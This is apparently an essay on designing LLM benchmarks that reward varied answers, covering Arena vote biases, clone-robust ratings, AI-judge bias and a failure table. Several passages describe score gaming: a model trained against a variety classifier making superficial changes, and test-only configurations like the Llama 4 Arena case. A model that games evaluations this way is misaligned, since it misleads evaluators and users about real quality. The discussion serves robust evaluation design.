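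Showing voters more than two answers at once, as Raghavan suggests, might penalize that kind of imitation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had language models choose among three answers. In results pooled over many requests, a near-copy did take votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but the effect was small, and it was weaker within a single request. People might judge differently from language models.

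Bakshi and colleagues also found a flaw in ordinary two-way votes. Across 1.8 million Arena votes, those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. These versions differ in only a few details, so voters have only those details to judge by. A developer that tests a new version against the old one may therefore overestimate how much a small change in style will help against other companies' models.

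Repeated questions can also distort rankings. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added redundant requests chosen to hurt a particular model, and pushed the top model down the Elo ranking. A rating based on game theory didn't change when the extra requests were exact copies, and changed only gradually when they were near-copies. A leaderboard like Arena could start more simply, by merging the 205 strawberry questions into one.

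The same problem arises when developers train on the votes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard way of fitting a reward model can give different results when someone adds copies of an answer. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but AI answers rarely match word for word. A useful method has to treat an answer with one adjective swapped for a synonym as adding almost no information.

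### Step 5: Test for failure

Each of the following can make a variety score rise without giving people better choices:

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random or poor variety | Distinct answers increase while ratings of single answers fall, or errors appear where only one answer is right | Set a minimum quality and include requests that have one answer |
| The score becomes the target | Scores rise on published requests but not on new ones, or people increasingly disagree with the classifier | Keep requests secret, replace them often and recheck the classifier on new models |
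| All models vary in the same way | Each model's score rises but the number of ideas in the pool doesn't | Score added value |
| Too few answers | The ranking changes when the builder collects a second set | Collect more answers where models are close |
| The AI judge prefers typical text | It gives common ideas higher marks than unusual ones that people like equally | Use human ratings, at least for unusual answers |

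NoveltyBench contains an example of the first failure. Of the 20 models in its table, all from 2025 or earlier, the smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers, 6.7 out of ten. Its utility was only 2.8, below the 3.3 of GPT-4o, which gave fewer than three distinct answers. A ranking by distinct answers alone would have put one of the weakest models first. Jain and colleagues try to avoid useless variety by telling the model what should differ, such as the plot of a story or the method for a calculation. In their tests, this increased variety where people want it without reducing agreement elsewhere.

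It is harder to tell when a developer is gaming the score. Azad and Baten gave GPT-5.4 a different personality for each slogan, and its ratio rose from 0.179 to 0.928 without retraining. If the developer builds such a change into the chatbot, users benefit and the higher score is deserved. But if it uses the personalities only during the test, it repeats the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, where voters judged a version that the public didn't get. Whoever runs the evaluation should therefore buy access like any customer and test the product with its default settings.

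A developer could also train a model against the classifier. The model might learn changes that the classifier counts as variety but readers ignore, such as moving the same story to another town. Keeping the requests secret wouldn't prevent this, because such changes work on any request. Only regularly comparing the classifier's results with human judgments would expose the problem.

The number of answers an evaluation needs depends on what its builder wants to know. Azad and Baten needed 50 answers for each of nine tasks, or 450 per model, and going from 40 to 50 answers changed their crowding estimates by at most about 0.1%. NoveltyBench needs 11,000 per model. But rare ideas keep turning up as the sample grows, even when the average is stable. An evaluation should therefore collect the same number of answers from every model. Otherwise, the developer with the largest budget will seem to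 have the model with the most ideas.

Human ratings cost more than sampling, so a builder may want to use an AI judge instead. NoveltyBench takes its quality ratings from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model whose name shows that it is related to Google's Gemma 2. The three highest utility scores all went to Gemma 2 models, possibly because the judge gives higher ratings to text that resembles its own family's. The largest Gemma had only 3.0 distinct answers but still outscored a Cohere model with 3.6. The Gemma models may nonetheless deserve their scores, and the smallest did give many distinct answers. Before relying on any judge, the builder should collect pairs of answers that people rate equally, one with a common idea and one with a rare idea, and check which the judge rates higher.

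### Find out whether developers respond

None of the studies behind these designs shows that a score for variety has changed what developers train. Researchers have applied NoveltyBench and the human-relative ratio to existing models and tested pluralistic rankings and You-Rank-We-Rank in simulations. Jung and colleagues tested their interface with ten people, who used it to choose models, not to build them. In Raman and colleagues' mathematical model, developers gain more from improving a skill when it is given more weight, but their data can't show whether real developers react that way.

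The best evidence that rankings influence developers comes from Meta's tuning of Llama 4 for voters on Arena, where the ranking rewarded popularity. This suggests that a variety score would need prestige similar to Arena's to have an effect. Even a benchmark that measured variety perfectly could leave models unchanged if only researchers read it.

Arena could check whether new models used fewer lists after style control became the default in May 2025, but other things changed at the same time, so a planned test would be better. A leaderboard could randomly choose half of its categories of open-ended requests and count variety toward scores only in those for the first year, while privately measuring it in all of them. If developers respond, new models should become more varied in the scored half than in the other. Training for varied stories might also make letters more varied, so a small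 difference between the halves wouldn't prove that rewarding variety had failed. If variety rose in both halves, the cause would be unclear, because developers might have made their models more varied anyway.
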